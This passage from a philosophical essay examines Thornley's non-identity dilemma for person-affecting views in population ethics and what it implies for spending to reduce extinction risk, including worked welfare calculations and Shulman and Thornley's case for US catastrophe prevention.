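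Thornley's second objection concerns the case where you *can't* bind yourself and have already created Amy. If you must now create Bobby, permissibility depends on past choices. If you need not, it depends on whether the levers are lashed together. MichaelStJules accepts that lashing matters in a sense, because it affects which options remain. On this proposal, any course of action that ends with only Amy is wrong as long as one that ends with only Bobby is still available. So we may not press the Amy button, pull the lashed levers, or set out to pull both separate levers. But once we have pulled the left lever, we can no longer end up with only Bobby, so we may pull the right one.

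This is the most promising of the replies. It correctly implies that the friend may have a new child or not, whatever happened years ago. It also forbids setting out to destroy the environment in two steps, but doesn't require sterilization once preservation is impossible.

The proposal's implications are less clear for someone who creates Amy, sincerely plans to create Bobby, and then changes their mind. If only plans matter, this person never acted wrongly, yet they brought about the result that wide views forbid. If their actual later choice matters instead, it was wrong to create Amy, although they could not have known it.

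### Options that we can't rank

Permissibility can depend on past choices. If you promised yesterday to lend me your car, you ought to lend it to me today. But most obligations like this are owed to someone. Your friend wouldn't owe it to the first child to have a second, which is why the friend case seems odd.

A closer parallel is a choice between options that we can't rank. Such choices arise on the *Imprecise Exchange Rates View*, which Thornley defends in one chapter of the thesis. On this view, there is no single correct rate for trading off the different goods in a life, such as happiness and love, so sometimes neither of two populations is at least as good as the other.

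Suppose that one population has more happiness and another has more love, and that we can't rank them. If we make the first population slightly happier, we may still be unable to rank it against the second. Now suppose we choose the loving population over the slightly happier one, and later choose the original, less happy population over the loving one. If we may choose any option that isn't worse than an available alternative, both choices are permissible. But we would not be permitted to choose the original population directly over the slightly happier one.

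The environment case has the same structure. We first choose no future people over wonderful lives, and then mediocre lives over no future people. So anyone who combines the Imprecise Exchange Rates View with this rule about permissibility has to answer the question Thornley raises about wide views: may we do in two steps what we may not do in one, or does the first choice restrict the second?

This weakens the objection considerably. Many people think some options can't be ranked, and they don't usually abandon that belief because of what it implies about successive choices. Still, while it is easy to see why we might be unable to rank a population with more happiness against one with more love, a defender of a wide view needs some other explanation of why a wonderful life is no better than no life at all.

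### Pummer's view and the levers

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer tries to keep the procreation asymmetry while explaining why it is often wrong to create the worse-off person. The explanation relies on two kinds of reasons. A *requiring* reason can make an act obligatory, while a *permitting* reason can only make it permissible to act against requiring reasons. For example, if you could save a stranger only by losing your legs, that loss would make it permissible not to save them, but not obligatory.

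On this view, the suffering in a person's life gives us a requiring reason not to create them, while the happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create them. An act is wrong if the requiring reasons favor some alternative overall and the permitting reasons for the act aren't strong enough. The permitting reasons are also comparative, so Amy's happiness helps justify creating her instead of Bobby only if she would have more of it than he would.

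Pummer applies this to a choice between creating nobody, creating Amy with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, and creating Bobby with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. We may create nobody or create Bobby, but it is wrong to create Amy, because her suffering counts against it and she would be no happier than Bobby. If Bobby weren't an option, Amy's 60 years of happiness would be enough to make creating her permissible.

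We can apply the view to these two lives in the lever case, though Pummer doesn't draw these conclusions. If the levers are lashed together, pulling both is wrong because it creates Amy instead of Bobby. If they are separate and we judge each choice by itself, we may create Amy rather than nobody, and may then decline to create Bobby, because his happiness gives us no requiring reason to create him. So the view is permissive, and its verdict depends on whether the levers are lashed together. Risberg's explanation doesn't help, because the view forbids the button that creates only Amy even when we have all four buttons. Pummer could instead judge both choices together as a plan, but would then have to say which of the two pulls is wrong.

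When neither life contains any suffering, Pummer's view instead permits us to create Amy with 40 years of happiness rather than Bobby with 60. Pummer suggests that this seems wrong only because we find it hard to imagine a life with no suffering. In this case, the view behaves like a narrow one, so we can test it on Expanded Non-Identity by treating the welfare levels as amounts of happiness.

Pummer also holds that there is a requiring reason to make a person happier rather than less happy if we create that same person either way. Amy gets 10 if we create both people and 1 if we create only her, so creating only Amy is wrong. Bobby gets 100 alone and 10 with Amy, and creating both produces less total happiness than creating only Bobby, so creating both is wrong too. The only permissible option is to create Bobby alone. But if we couldn't create both, it would be permissible to create only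 Amy, so the view implies that Losers Can Dislodge Winners.

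## From the dilemma to preventing human extinction

Preventing human extinction saves the people alive at the time and lets later generations exist. On person-affecting views, letting later generations exist is not a moral gain. In a passage quoted in *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that, on such a view, extinction would be bad "only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse".

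The dilemma could therefore affect how much we should spend on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. EJT wrote a forum post for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. EJT argues that they are probably spending far too much on these risks if person-affecting views are true, and that they and the rest of the world are probably spending far too little if the views are false. EJT adds that humanity might survive the arrival of advanced AI and then create far too few happy people.

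We can set out Thornley's inference in steps:

1. Every person-affecting view is false.
2. So some other view in population ethics is true.
3. On many of the other views, the prospect of happy future generations gives us an additional reason to reduce the risk of extinction.
4. There could be a great many future people with very good lives, so on many of these views the additional reason is strong.
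5. So individuals and governments should be doing more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

The abstract of *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* calls the last step only "one plausible practical upshot". This caution is appropriate, because steps 3 and 4 cover only "many" views, and the true view might not be among them.

The first step doesn't have to depend on the dilemma. Tomi Francis argues against person-affecting views of what is better, with arguments about Adam and Eve and about adding ten billion people. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to argue that these views either share the problems of their impersonal rivals or aren't really person-affecting.

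### What we are required to do

If the Deontic Principle of Neutrality is false, then in at least one case where all else is equal, creating people with good lives is either required or forbidden. Thornley concludes that it is sometimes required. But someone who thinks it is always wrong to create people also rejects the principle, and might welcome a painless extinction. To exclude this possibility, we need to add that we may create people with wonderful lives when nobody else is affected, which almost everyone accepts.

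It is harder to say how much the requirement demands. Suppose Thornley is right that we must press the button that creates a distant flourishing society when doing so requires no sacrifice. If pressing it meant losing a finger or a year's income, all else would no longer be equal, so the requirement wouldn't settle whether we must press it. Thornley relies on this limit when he says that real parents aren't obliged to have children. The same limit applies when a government taxes people to pay for vaccine research. To decide such cases, we need to know how much possible lives count against losses to existing people, which the dilemma doesn't establish.

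The two cases still differ in an important way. Raising a child takes years of a parent's life, whereas a government can spread the cost of preventing extinction over millions of taxpayers. Many generations may also depend on the result. So a view that gives possible lives only modest weight could imply that the parents need not have the child but that taxpayers must still contribute a lot.

### A one-point cut in the risk

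An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the choice of view. Suppose that extinction would cause each of the 8 billion people now alive to lose 40 points of welfare, and that if we survive, a trillion future people will have lives at welfare level 80. Suppose also that a program would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%.

The expected benefit to existing people is 1% × 8 billion × 40, or 3.2 billion points. If only they count, the program is worth a loss of at most 0.4 points per existing person. The expected benefit to future people is 1% × 1 trillion × 80, or 800 billion points. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, the program is worth about 250 times as much as it is if only existing people count. It would be worth a loss of 100 points per existing person, which is more than the 40 points each would lose through extinction.

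*Critical-level views* also add up welfare, but first subtract a fixed number from each life. The subtraction makes no difference for people who exist either way, but it can make a large difference for people whose existence depends on what we do:

| View | Existing people | Future people | Value of the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing people only | 3.2 billion | 0 | 3.2 billion |
| Total view | 3.2 billion | 800 billion | 803.2 billion |
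| Critical level of 60 | 3.2 billion | 200 billion | 203.2 billion |
| Critical level of 90 | 3.2 billion | −100 billion | −96.8 billion |

With a critical level of 90, the program makes things worse, even though everyone it allows to exist would have a good life.

*Critical-range views* use a range of levels, and one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every level in the range. If the range runs from 60 to 90, we can't rank having the program against not having it. If we may choose any option that isn't worse than an alternative, we may turn the program down even if it is free and would save people now alive.

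None of these views is person-affecting in Thornley's sense. With a critical level of 60, for example, creating Bobby at 100 makes things better and creating Amy at 1 makes things worse. So the dilemma doesn't count against them, and step 3 needs other arguments, some of which Thornley offers in the thesis. If it is all-or-nothing whether two stretches of experience belong to the same life, then severing one synapse and erasing one faint memory could turn one life into two. We would then have to subtract the critical level twice, which could make the population significantly worse. Thornley concludes that we should become more confident in the total view, and that this makes ensuring humanity's survival more important relative to improving the future if we survive.

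Step 4 concerns the size of the future population. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that the expected number of future people is enormous even on conservative estimates. My figure of a trillion assumes that humanity also survives later dangers. Suppose instead that there are 10 billion people per century and that every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. If we survive this century, we can expect five more on average, with 50 billion people. The program's benefit to future people falls from 800 billion points to 40 billion, but that is still more than twelve times the benefit to existing people.

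Another worry is that we can't predict the effects of our actions on the far future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) examines a version of this objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. The objection applies less to extinction than to most long-run effects because extinction is permanent. Whether a given treaty reduces the risk of extinction can be very hard to tell, but that is equally a problem when we consider only the people alive now.

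We might also accept steps 1 to 4 and still spend the money on something other than preventing extinction. The forum post *is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* summarizes a chapter that accepts that more good lives are better and that most of them lie in the far future. Bed nets, fertility norms and the supply of natural resources also affect how many people live, so we could act on these premises in other ways.

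### The case from existing people

We can also reach a conclusion much like step 5 without the other steps. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so many would fall short of extinction.

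The calculation goes as follows:

1. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
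4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years brings the value down to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

The 0.1-point reduction is the least certain number, and it is a judgment rather than a measurement. But the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States.

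They think the longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide for democratic governments, because it implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps by cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. *It's Good To Create Happy People* cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that each dollar spent reducing existential risk adds 10 billion people to the expected future population. If we count those people equally, spending a single dollar this way could matter more than the lives of everyone alive today.

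Voters would reject a policy built on that comparison, but this doesn't show the comparison is wrong. A longtermist could agree about governments and still think individuals should give far more. Shulman and Thornley also think ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. The main exceptions are projects that do little for people now alive, such as refuges to help civilization recover after a future catastrophe. The case for these projects depends heavily on whether we have reason to create future people.

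### What asymmetric views imply

Person-affecting views can also give the long-term future some importance. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) develops theories of the procreation asymmetry that also cover choices under uncertainty.

Some theories of this kind seem to favor extinction. Let Adam stand for the current generation, with a welfare level of 10 whatever we do. We can also create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, along with Abel, whose welfare would be −1. If only complaints matter, we ought to create nobody, because only Abel would have a complaint. Any long future will contain some bad lives, so by the same reasoning we ought to prevent it. Thomas doesn't find this compelling. Eve's and Cain's good lives might justify creating all three people, even though they can't make it obligatory.

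A second choice is about costs. Suppose that creating three people with good lives would bring Adam down from 10 to 9. On a *hard* view this is wrong, and on a *soft* view it is permissible. Thomas sketches a view that is both wide and hard, which compares two outcomes by adding up three things:

- the effect on people who exist in both outcomes;
- the effect on the welfare of the other people, leaving out any surplus in the larger population;
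- the welfare of the surplus people, but only if their lives are bad.

In the invented program, the additional future people are surplus and have good lives, so they add nothing. The program is worth only the 3.2 billion points it gives to existing people. But suppose humanity will survive anyway, and we have a 1% chance of replacing a trillion future people at 80 with a different trillion at 81. No one is surplus in this case, so the improvement counts in full and is worth 10 billion points. On this view, slightly better future lives can matter more than a lower risk of extinction.

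Thomas concludes that the asymmetry makes the long-run future less important in a sense. But many asymmetric views still require the current generation to make sacrifices to improve future lives, and a great many support making bad future lives fewer and less bad. A defender of such a view can therefore care a lot about the far future without accepting Thornley's additional reason to prevent extinction.

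### Putting existing people first

In a comment on EJT's post, Lukas Gloor challenges step 2, which assumes that one view in population ethics is true. Gloor denies that there is an objective theory of what is valuable, and compares "doing the most moral thing" to "athletic fitness", which can mean one thing for a sprinter and another for a marathon runner. On this view, one person may reasonably give possible people full weight, while another prioritizes existing people and people who will exist anyway.

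Gloor compares the second person to a utilitarian parent who cares mainly about humanity but wouldn't neglect their own children so badly as to violate every defensible standard of parenting. Similarly, we could owe possible people only some minimal consideration, without having to work out what would be best for everyone we might create.

Another commenter, Jack Malde, doubts the comparison. We may accept parents' favoritism toward their children because parents love them so much, and because a world of neglected children would go badly for everyone. Neither reason supports favoring existing people over possible ones. That weakens the analogy, but Gloor's main claim is that impartiality has no single meaning once our choices affect who will exist.

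Thornley answers that the post already considers giving up claims about what is better, and that its arguments about permissibility don't rely on such claims. Gloor concedes that the dilemma needs a reply and offers the view about effort and consideration discussed earlier, which still has to deal with the two levers. But the levers are a problem for the minimal rules for creating people, which Gloor could revise while still putting existing people first.

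The flourishing-society button is a more direct test, because pressing it would take nothing from existing people. Gloor asks us only to avoid choices that disregard possible people's interests on every plausible account of those interests. On some accounts, people lose nothing by never existing, so Gloor's standard seems to permit us not to press the button. Anyone who shares Thornley's judgment about the button will find this standard too weak. Someone who accepts the standard can still support Shulman and Thornley's package for the sake of existing people, but has little reason to pay for refuges that only later generations would use.
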